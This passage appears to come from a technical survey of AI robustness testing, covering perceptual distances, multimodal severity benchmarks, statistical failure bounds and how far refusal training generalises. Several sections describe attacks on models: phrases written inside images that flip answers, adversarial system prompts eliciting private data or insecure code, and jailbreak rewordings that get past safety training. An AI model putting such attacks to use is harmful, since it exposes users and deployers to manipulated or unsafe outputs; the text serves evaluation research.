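One solution is to search over three numbers instead of the pixel values: the horizontal shift, the vertical shift and the angle of rotation. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) uses this approach. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) combines several kinds of change in sequence, such as a small pixel perturbation followed by a small shift, each with its own limit. Image researchers thus ended up with transformation rules much like those for text.

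Shifting an image can change the answers that current kinds of model give. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted images sideways by up to 16 pixels, wrapping the pixels pushed off one edge around to the other. GPT-4o changed its answer under at least one shift for 19% of 560 images, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so for 17%.

### Distances borrowed from a network

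Another solution is to compare what a trained image network computes from the two pictures. The best-known distance of this kind is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). In simplified form, it is

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = ‖φ(*x*) − φ(*x*′)‖₂,

where φ(*x*) is the list of the network's activations for image *x*, scaled so that no layer dominates. The hope is that activations respond to shapes and textures, so that a slight shift changes them little and a missing object changes them a lot. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) notes that LPIPS matches human perception better than SSIM, an older formula that compares local brightness, contrast and structure.

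Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), used LPIPS to define the neighbourhood for attacks and defences. They conclude that it closely approximates the set of changes that fool a model but that people cannot see. But an earlier behavioural study, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), found that none of the measures it tested, which were pixel norms, SSIM and a deep-network representation, fitted human perception.

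LPIPS also inherits the weaknesses of its network. *E-LPIPS* (2019) searched for tiny pixel changes that make LPIPS as large as possible. With one network, the LPIPS distance between the original and the altered image was 3.12 times the average distance between two different images in the dataset, and with another network it was 1.74 times. The altered images still looked very similar to the originals. *R-LPIPS* (2023) reports the same problem when no pixel value changes by more than 0.05.

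An LPIPS neighbourhood can therefore leave out images that a person could hardly tell from the original. This does little harm if the tester only wants to copy the original's label to nearby images, but an attacker could use the images left out. A tester should also avoid taking the activations from the classifier under test, because the neighbourhood would shrink wherever that classifier is sensitive.

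### Sound

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure values, thousands for each second, so the same norms apply and fail in the same way. A steady 500-hertz tone repeats every 2 milliseconds, so delaying it by 1 millisecond turns every peak into a trough. A listener would hear no difference, but under these norms the delayed tone is twice as far from the original as silence is.

For noise, engineers use the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), which is a relative ℓ₂ distance:

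‖noise‖₂ / ‖recording‖₂ = 10^(−dB/20).

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the noise has a tenth of the recording's amplitude. At 0 dB the two are equal, and at −20 dB the noise has ten times the recording's amplitude. *AnchorPrompt* (2026) tests audio models across this range and also silences between 20% and 100% of a recording. It treats refusing to answer as the correct response at −20 dB or in complete silence. So beyond some distance from the original recording, a model that keeps its original answer is wrong.

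Models can tolerate a lot of noise when only the words matter. In *AudioJudge* (2025), GPT-4o-Audio judged spoken chatbot replies. With noise almost as loud as the speech (a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 dB), it kept 73% to 93% of its judgements, depending on the original verdict.

It is harder to define a radius for changes in accent or echo. When a second speaker reads the same sentence, nearly every number in the recording changes, and there is no obvious way to say that one accent is twice as far away as another. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) compared models' answers across accents and speakers' genders and found agreement of about 0.4 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Changing the order of the answer options affected the models more. In *VCB Bench* (2025), adding an echo halved the score of the model Step-Audio 2 mini from 76 to 38, although several other disturbances had little effect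 on the best models.

### What is one word worth in pixels?

Suppose a prompt consists of an image and a question, and the tester already has a distance for each, *d*ᵢ for the image and *d*ₜ for the text. They can set separate limits,

*d*ᵢ ≤ εᵢ and *d*ₜ ≤ εₜ,

or limit a weighted sum,

*d*ᵢ + λ*d*ₜ ≤ ε.

With separate limits of 0.1 for the image and two words for the text, an input can reach both limits at once and still count as nearby. With a weighted sum, where each changed word adds λ = 0.05 to the image distance and the total limit is ε = 0.1, an input with two changed words counts as nearby only if the image is unchanged.

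The weight λ sets how much change in one part of the input counts as equal to a given change in the other, so the choice of λ can determine which of two models looks more robust. In this invented example, each model's nearest failure is the smallest change to either part that causes an error.

| Model | Smallest image change that causes an error | Smallest text change that causes an error | Nearest failure, λ = 0.05 | Nearest failure, λ = 0.02 |
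|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 3 words | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.08 | 1 word | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Model B is more robust if a one-word change counts as 0.05, but model A is more robust if it counts as 0.02. If both parts have a metric, their weighted sum is a metric for every positive λ, so this requirement doesn't determine which rate to use. A tester could pick the rate at which people notice text and image changes equally often, or the rate at which both are equally likely to alter the correct answer. These rates would probably differ, and each would vary from prompt to prompt because some changes matter more than others. For example, changing "left" to "right" matters more than changing "big" to "large", and erasing a decimal point from an image matters more than erasing a speck of dust.

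Separate limits avoid λ, but the tester still has to choose two radii that are in some sense comparable. Using the same number for both does not make them comparable. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) reports attacks at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 on images, video, audio and thermal pictures, but a change of 8/255 need not be equally noticeable in all of them.

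Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026) used both approaches in *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*. Their program, MoST, searches for changes that stop a model from locating objects in a picture. Every kind of change has a severity from 0 to 1, and the severities for image and text share a total budget of 1. The search stops early if it finds a failure within separate limits for image and text: an average pixel change of about 0.1 and a cosine distance of 0.3 between the embeddings of the original and changed prompts. They warn that the image and text budgets are not directly equivalent.

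They then combine everything into one score, which multiplies the loss in accuracy by

1 − (average size of the changes).

The average covers only the parts that changed, which favours joint changes. Suppose a test edits the prompt by 0.2 and causes a failure, so the multiplier is 0.8. Adding a barely visible image change of 0.04 lowers the average to 0.12 and raises the multiplier to 0.88, even though the input is now further from the original. The finding that joint changes never scored significantly worse than single ones therefore means little.

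The evidence is stronger that joint tests needed significantly smaller text edits than text-only tests in 12 of 16 combinations of model and scene type, with about the same success rate. However, some inputs were altered too much, and people found the altered image and prompt clear enough to do the task in only 60–76% of assessments, depending on the model.

### A shared space for images and text

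Some models embed images and text in the same space, which seems to offer a common unit of distance. The best-known is CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text. Contrastive training moves each image's embedding closer to its own caption's embedding and further from those of other captions.

Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that CLIP's image and text embeddings nevertheless occupy two completely separate regions. They called this the modality gap. A small example with embeddings of three numbers shows what it does:

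| Item | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the dog photo |
|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 1 |
| Cat photo | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| "a dog" | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.28 |
| "a cat" | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | −0.36 |

The model can still pick the right caption for the dog photo, because "a dog" scores higher than "a cat". But the dog photo is closer to the cat photo than to its own caption, so any neighbourhood around it large enough to include "a dog" also includes the cat photo.

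Liang and colleagues traced the gap to the networks' random starting values. An untrained network's outputs already lie in a narrow cone, the cone differs between networks, and contrastive training keeps the two cones apart. Later work disputes this explanation. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) found that the gap appears even when training starts without one, and that only a few of the embedding's dimensions drive it. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, found a gap even when both networks process the same kind of data, and they attribute it to the training objective. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), no one has yet fully explained the mechanism.

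Testers care more about whether they can remove the gap. In the example, subtracting the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average text embedding from each text embedding puts every photo exactly on its caption. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) found that in real embeddings, the difference in averages accounts for most of the gap, but removing it leaves part of the mismatch. Fahim and colleagues changed the training objective instead, which closed the gap and improved image classification.

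A tester can also avoid comparing images with text by measuring how far the image moved and how far the caption moved, then adding the two distances. A constant offset between the image and text regions doesn't affect the sum. This method still assumes that a given distance represents the same amount of change in both regions, which could be false even if the regions had the same average.

### When the parts disagree

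Suppose a prompt contains a photo of a red car, the caption "a red car", and the question "What colour is the car?" Changing the caption to "a blue car" is a one-word edit, but the caption then contradicts the photo. Recolouring the car blue in the photo without changing the caption also creates a conflict. Making both changes keeps the prompt consistent and changes the correct answer to "blue".

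With separate limits or a weighted sum, any neighbourhood that contains the consistent blue prompt also contains both contradictory prompts, because each contradictory prompt changes only one part. A joint distance measures how much each part has changed, but not whether the parts still agree.

Whether a model should answer when parts of its input contradict each other depends on how much of the original material remains. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) starts with video, audio and text about the same subject and replaces one or more of them with material about other subjects. Human annotators judged that the model should decline to answer in about 98% of cases when all three were replaced, but in at most 4% when one original part remained, because that part was usually enough to answer the question.

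Text can also appear inside the image, where a limit on changes to the prompt's words does not apply. Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote phrases such as *Answer "No"* in red near the centre of each picture. On 92% of images, at least one such phrase changed GPT-4o's answer, compared with 41% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The writing rarely hid anything relevant, so the correct answer to the typed question stayed the same. A threat model that omits text in images has a serious gap, since an attacker who cannot edit the prompt may still be able to supply the picture.

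### How recent benchmarks match severity

Benchmarks usually replace a distance with levels of severity. Three from 2026 do this differently:

- Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, apply 49 kinds of change to images and leave the text alone. Most have three levels, ordered by how distorted the picture looks.
- Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, damage text, pictures and sound, separately and together, at nominal severities of 10, 30, 50 and 70.
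- Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, combine five kinds of image change with five kinds of typing or formatting error in the question, each at four levels.

None of them shows that a given level is equally severe for images and text. In M3-Test, for example, level 4 of one image change uses a blur radius of 6 pixels, while level 4 of one text change gives each eligible word a 48% chance of a typo. Wan and Wang measured the size of the changes separately for images and questions.

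Severity levels are hard to compare even among images. On average across nine open models, the mildest glass blur, which scrambles pixels locally, lowered scores on MMBench, a test of visual questions, by 8.1 percentage points. The strongest reduction in brightness lowered them by only 1.6. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models are sensitive to spatial changes. The drops of 6.9 points from flipping images left to right and 10.1 from inverting the colours are harder to interpret, because a flip changes the correct answer to "Which cup is on the left?" and inversion changes the answer to "What colour is the cup?" The benchmark kept the original answers, so some responses marked wrong may have been correct.

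A small drop can also mean that a model is barely using the image. On MMMU-Pro, a set of harder academic questions, removing the image lowered scores by only 11.9 points on average, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. Inverting the colours lowered MMMU-Pro scores by 1.4 points, which is therefore weak evidence of robust vision.

Kang and colleagues tested 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 273 examples. At a nominal severity of 70, deleting words lowered every model's accuracy by 9.5 to 13.6 points, while lowering the picture's resolution changed accuracy by −3.2 to +1.4 points. The severity scale also failed to order combined changes correctly. When the picture was very noisy, all 14 models did worse with lightly damaged text than with heavily damaged text. One possible reason is that models rely on text that looks mostly intact but use other evidence when the text is obviously broken.

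Human checks on the altered inputs improved validity but introduced a bias. Annotators rejected 36% of the pictures and recordings at severity 70 as impossible to interpret, including 83% of those with parts of the picture covered. The remaining ones were probably easier, so the measured drops in performance are likely too small.

### Failures that need both changes

M3-Test gives the clearest evidence that testing each part of an input separately is not enough. Wan and Wang tested four open models on 1,500 questions about images, using 20 changes to the image, 20 to the question, and all 400 combinations. The program never edited digits, negations, or words for direction and quantity in the questions. Two annotators checked 300 altered questions and found that all of them kept their meaning.

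In one case, BLIP-2 correctly answered that a mouse pad was on the left. It gave the same answer after light image compression, and when a typo turned "side" into "sode". With both changes together, it answered "middle".

The table covers questions that a model answered correctly in the original form and under all 40 single changes.

| Model | Questions that passed | Combined tests failed | Questions with at least one failure |
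|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 540 | 0.5% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 658 | 0.4% | 25.8% |

If Qwen2.5-VL's failures had been spread evenly at random, about 87% of its questions would have had at least one. The failures are therefore concentrated in certain questions, and an average over all tests hides this. About 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang ran the tests again, so most were not random variation. But Wan and Wang tested each question with ten times as many combined changes as single ones, so 400 single changes might have exposed failures on some of the same questions.

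Testing only the strongest changes misses some failures. Among questions that also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL failed a combination with at least one weaker change. Each strength level is randomized separately, so a stronger typo setting can leave alone a word that a weaker one changed.

Most joint failures may be two small effects adding up. Suppose the correct answer leads by a margin of 2, an image change reduces that margin by 1.2, and a text change reduces it by 1.1. The model still answers correctly after either change alone, but not after both. *VLTest* (2026) checked this for joint failures where the model's output scores were available, and adding the separate effects predicted all but 16.5% of them. A tester who can see a model's scores could therefore use single changes to find questions where the margin shrinks, and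 try combined changes on those first.

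## What do results on tested prompts show about untested ones?

Results from running a chatbot on 300 prompts extend to other prompts only through a proof or an assumption that connects them. One such proof, a certificate, covers every text within a set number of edits of a tested one, but it works only for classifiers and small changes. A tester can instead specify a probability distribution over prompts, test the system on a random sample from it, and use the results to estimate how often the system fails on the rest.

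### A distribution in place of a neighbourhood

The rail company's policy allows refunds on Advance tickets cancelled at least 14 days before travel. Suppose a tester writes a program that picks a number of days from 1 to 30, one of 50 wordings of the question, and one of the 120 possible orders of the five policy passages, all with equal probability. The program can produce 180,000 prompts, and the tester can find the correct decision for each by comparing the number of days with 14.

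This method needs no distance or radius, but the tester has to choose the probabilities, which affect the result. Suppose the chatbot misreads "at least 14 days" as "more than 14 days", so it fails only when the number is exactly 14. Its failure rate is 1 in 30, or 3.3%. If the program picked from 1 to 300 days instead, the failure rate would be 0.33%, and a random sample of 300 prompts would miss the fault 37% of the time.

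### No failures in 300 samples

If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 independent samples is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

This is the simplest case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which two statisticians published in 1934. With *x* failures in *n* samples, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the *p* that solves

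Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05,

where the sum runs from *k* = 0 to *x*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. A two-sided interval splits the 5% between its two ends, so for no failures its upper end is 1.2%.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 1%, fewer than 5% of such samples would contain no failures. The bound is the same whether the distribution contains 180,000 prompts or 10¹⁰⁰, which is a major advantage over checking every neighbour. It requires random sampling, so 300 hand-picked prompts would not justify it.

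### What the 1% leaves open

At a failure rate just under 1%, a chatbot that answers a million questions a day would get nearly 10,000 of them wrong. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million samples without a failure.

The prompts that people send may also differ from the ones in the test. If every prompt is at most five times as likely in real use as in the test, the failure rate in real use is at most five times as high, so the bound becomes 5%. But passengers may send prompts that the tester's program could never produce, such as a question about two tickets at once, and the bound does not cover those.

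It also helps little against an attacker, who does not pick prompts at random. A 1% failure rate allows 1,800 failing prompts among the 180,000, and an attacker who finds one of them can send it every time.

### Writing the distribution down

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for defining distributions over prompts. A Lumos program starts from a graph whose nodes represent things such as diseases, questions or objects on a road, with edges between related ones. The program picks nodes at random, using probabilities the programmer sets, and inserts them into a template. For a medical chatbot, the template might ask which drug treats one disease but is unsafe for people with another.

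The program then sends the prompt to the model, and an automatic judge marks the reply. Lumos repeats this for the chosen number of samples and calculates the bound. The judge and any other tools must not carry information from one run to the next, or the samples would not be independent.

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two small vision-language models on simulated driving scenes. The table gives 95% intervals for the share of correct answers.

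| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava 1.5 7B | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL 7B | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava 1.5 7B | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL 7B | 49–61% | 79–90% |

They report 200 scenes for each interval. (Qwen2-VL's score of 83.2% on right turns in clear weather is impossible with 200 scenes, but it would fit 208 correct answers out of 250.)

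Rain alone lowered Qwen2-VL's accuracy on right turns from at least 78% to at most 10%. A valid bound for one distribution can therefore be useless for another that differs in only one respect. The right turn was always possible in these scenes, and both models did better on questions about stopping when it was raining, so rain may mainly have made the models more cautious. Some scenes with a blocked turn would have helped to distinguish caution from good judgement.

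### One prompt or many

A model's replies to one prompt can vary, so a test can sample prompts, replies or both. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. If a tester samples 300 replies to that prompt and none is harmful, the 1% bound applies only to that prompt.

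Drawing one reply to each of 300 prompts gives a bound on the average rate of harmful replies over the distribution, but models with the same average can behave very differently. Suppose model A has a 0.5% chance of giving a harmful reply to any prompt, while model B always gives a harmful reply to 0.5% of prompts and never to the others. A test with one reply per prompt cannot distinguish them. But someone who sends model A the same prompt 1,000 times has a 99% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. With model B, repeating a prompt never changes whether the reply is harmful, so that person would need to find one of the few bad prompts.

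Sampling also often gives an uninformative lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply. In one of Nazeri and colleagues' examples, none of the replies sampled at a temperature of 0.7 were harmful, so the lower bound was zero. They instead search the tree of possible replies, in which each branch adds a token, and steer the search towards harmful ones. The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful replies found gives a lower bound that holds with certainty, as long as the automatic judge's labels define what counts as harmful. This method can show that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe, because the search may have missed harmful replies.

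### Exact bounds for each prompt

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, search the same kind of tree but get bounds on both sides. Their program always extends the most probable unfinished reply, and an automatic checker marks each finished reply as acceptable or unacceptable. At any point:

- the lower bound is the total probability of the acceptable replies found so far;
- the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the unacceptable replies found so far.

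In their worked example, a prompt asks for a command that lists files, and replies containing certain dangerous commands are unacceptable. After eight runs of the model, the program has found acceptable replies with a total probability of 0.58 and unacceptable replies with a total probability of 0.09. The probability of an acceptable reply is therefore between 0.58 and 0.91.

Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable reply is below 0.9. BEAVER certifies a prompt as risky if its upper bound on this probability is below 0.9, and as safe if its lower bound is at least 0.9. Otherwise, as in the example, it leaves the prompt undecided.

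They then combined these exact bounds with sampling, drawing 300 prompts for each of three tasks from a distribution that pairs ordinary test requests with adversarial system prompts. The table gives the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of prompts that BEAVER would certify as risky.

| Model | Reveals a real email address | Writes insecure code | Writes toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 45.2–56.8% | 29.0–40.0% | 13.8–22.8% |
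| Qwen3 30B | 46.5–58.1% | 27.1–37.9% | 25.8–36.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48.2–59.7% | 34.4–45.8% | 83.0–90.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.6–54.1% | 33.4–44.8% | 90.3–96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5–56.1% | 45.9–57.4% | 89.5–95.6% |

Open prompts count as not risky, so the lower end of each interval is also a lower bound on the true share of risky prompts, but the upper end may be too low. For Qwen3 4B on insecure code, BEAVER certified 103 prompts as risky and 54 as safe, and left 143 open. If we count the open prompts as risky, the upper end rises from 40% to about 86%. These results are good evidence that the models are often unsafe under such prompts, but much weaker evidence of how often they are safe.

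The distributions are also narrow. The one for email addresses contains 10,000 prompts, made by pairing each of 50 requests with 200 system prompts. The result extends to untested combinations of these requests and system prompts, but not to new requests or to ordinary users' prompts. Sampling was hardly necessary, because BEAVER took a reported average of 0.4 seconds per prompt and could have checked all 10,000 in a little over an hour per model.

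On toxic text, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a program that drew replies at random and added up their probabilities. But both methods had to establish the risk with certainty. A tester who accepts a small chance of error could often use very few replies. If a model gave unacceptable replies to a prompt at most 10% of the time, two tries would both give unacceptable replies at most 1% of the time.

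BEAVER also needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it to test many commercial models, and it takes a lot of computation for long replies. Wadhwa and colleagues capped replies at 16 or 32 tokens, much shorter than a typical chatbot reply.

Chaudhary and colleagues combined BEAVER with Lumos by averaging the per-prompt bounds over 50 prompts and widening the result to allow for sampling error. They repeated this for ten distributions. For Qwen3 4B, the probability of not revealing private data was between 52% and 76% on average. When they drew one reply per prompt with the model's default settings, the interval was 94–99%. They attribute the difference to the settings, since BEAVER's bounds cover the model's full range of possible replies. A tester should therefore calculate bounds for the settings that the deployed system will use.

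### Failures too rare to sample

If a model fails on one prompt in ten million, a random sample of 65,000 prompts has less than a 1% chance of including a failure. The estimated failure rate will almost always be zero, the same as for a model that never fails.

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares several methods of estimating such small probabilities. The task was a simple one, to estimate how often a model given random inputs would rate a particular token most likely to come next. The models had one, two or four layers, and the true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. The researchers established these probabilities with very large samples, then allowed each method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

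Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, *q*, in which failures are more common, and corrects for the change. If *P* is the original distribution, each failing input *x* counts as *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) failures instead of one. Suppose a model fails exactly when a prompt contains a certain rare word, which appears in 1 in 100,000 prompts under *P*. If *q* includes the word half the time and leaves everything else unchanged, about half the samples fail. Each failure counts as 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, so the average over all samples is about 0.00001, which matches the failure rate under *P*.

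In practice, nobody knows in advance which words cause the failure. ARC's two versions of importance sampling use gradients to find tokens that make the target output more likely. The first treats each position in the input separately. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. The second version did better on the larger models.

ARC also tried activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and estimates how often those numbers would reach values that produce the target output. This method doesn't require finding a failing input. One version splits each set of numbers into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and recombines them, so that 1,000 real samples give a million artificial ones.

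Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, but ARC is more interested in extrapolation, because finding a failing input can be practically impossible. For example, a model might fail only when a cryptographic hash of its input takes one particular value. Nobody could find such inputs by searching, but we can still estimate how common they are by treating the hash as random.

These are estimates rather than guaranteed bounds. If *q* rarely produces one kind of failing input, importance sampling will usually give too low an estimate. The test was also far from normal use, since each input token was independent of the others and the output was a single token.

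Rare-event methods might eventually also help when the distribution of inputs changes. ARC suggests testing on a distribution wide enough to give some probability, however small, to every input that a system could receive in use. A failure that is common in use could then be extremely rare in the test, so plain sampling would not be enough.

### Does a fix carry over to nearby prompts?

When testers find a prompt that gets past a model's safety training, developers often train the model to refuse it, hoping that the model will also refuse similar prompts. *The Evaluation Game* (Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a game between an evaluator and a trainer. It treats a benchmark as all the versions of its prompts that the evaluator's transformations can produce, instead of a fixed list. In each round, the evaluator sends some prompts, and the trainer trains the model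 on them and possibly on transformed versions of them. The theory assumes that this training fixes every prompt within a distance ε of a training prompt.

The simplest example puts the prompts on a circle with a circumference of 1. The evaluator's transformation moves a prompt by 1/5, so there are five prompts, at 0, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5. The trainer's transformation moves a prompt by 1/3, so it takes the prompt at 0 to 1/3, which is 1/15 away from the evaluator's prompt at 2/5. If ε, the distance over which training generalises, is below 1/15, the transformed prompts do not help, and the trainer has to see all five originals. If ε is 0.08, just above 1/15, they do help, and three rounds are enough.

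Wang and colleagues tested whether refusals carry over to nearby prompts by fine-tuning versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 47 jailbreak prompts for training and 2,999 others for testing, and drew ten replies to each test prompt. Another language model judged whether each reply was a refusal.

Wang and colleagues used embeddings from the models before fine-tuning to measure the straight-line distance from each test prompt to the nearest of the 47 training prompts. They tried several ways of combining a prompt's token vectors into one, such as averaging them or using only the last one. With three of these methods, refusal rates depended strongly on distance in all three models, and the researchers conclude that the training generalised only locally.

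The fine-tuned models refused at most one in 30 harmless requests, and their scores on exam questions changed by no more than two percentage points.

The evidence for a causal effect is weaker than the evidence for a correlation. The statistical analysis fitted curves to the refusal rate after training rather than to the increase in refusals, so some of the pattern could have existed before training. The paper does plot the earlier rates for comparison. Prompts that are close in embedding space may also share a topic or style that affects refusals. Training used only 47 prompts, so the range could be different for a company that trains on far more. The result supports testing at various distances from the training data, but it doesn't establish a radius within which a model will refuse.

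If developers train on the 300 prompts in a test and then rerun them, finding no failures no longer justifies the 1% bound, because the model may have learned to refuse those prompts and little else. The tester needs to draw 300 new prompts after the training, which is easy with a declared distribution but not with a fixed public benchmark.

### Attackers who do not stay nearby

A threat model for prompts has to specify which parts of the prompt an attacker controls, such as the user's request or a retrieved document, and what the attacker can put there. It can also limit the distance from a known request. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, define the allowed prompts around a request *x* as every natural *x*′ with

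1 − cos(Enc(*x*), Enc(*x*′)) < ε.

Enc turns a prompt into an embedding, and a prompt is "natural" if it resembles the text in a language model's training data. Safety training has failed on natural rewordings of requests that models refuse. Addepalli and colleagues acknowledge that, because of the embedding gap, a prompt within ε of another is not always the same request.

Limiting distance from tested prompts is useful for studying how far safety training generalises, but a real attacker can write a prompt that isn't based on any of them.

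A low average failure rate offers little reassurance if an attacker can keep trying. With a failure rate of 1%, an attacker who draws 100 prompts independently from the same distribution has a 63% chance of at least one success, and a skilled attacker will do better than random draws.

When the attacker can send anything, testers mostly have to rely on attacking the system themselves. A successful attack proves that the system is vulnerable. If 300 attempts all fail, the tester cannot claim that at most 1% of future attacks will succeed, because the attempts are not a random sample of the ones attackers will make.
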